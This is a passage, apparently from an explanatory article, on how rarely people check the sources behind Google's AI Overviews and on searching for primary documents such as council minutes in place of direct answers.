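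Both studies also tested people who had a reason to check. In everyday use, Pew found that people clicked on a cited source on only 1% of pages with an Overview. If lessons tripled that figure, it would still be only 3%. Training can't replace accurate answers, though a few careful readers can help everyone else if they report mistakes and Google corrects them.

A more promising habit may be to search for the document instead of the answer. The woman could ask who would have recorded the pool's closure, then search for the council's minutes. She would also be more likely to see a list of sources first, because Google shows Overviews less often for searches that aren't questions. Nobody seems to have tested whether people who search this way find the right answer more often, and this habit wouldn't help if the council never put the minutes online.
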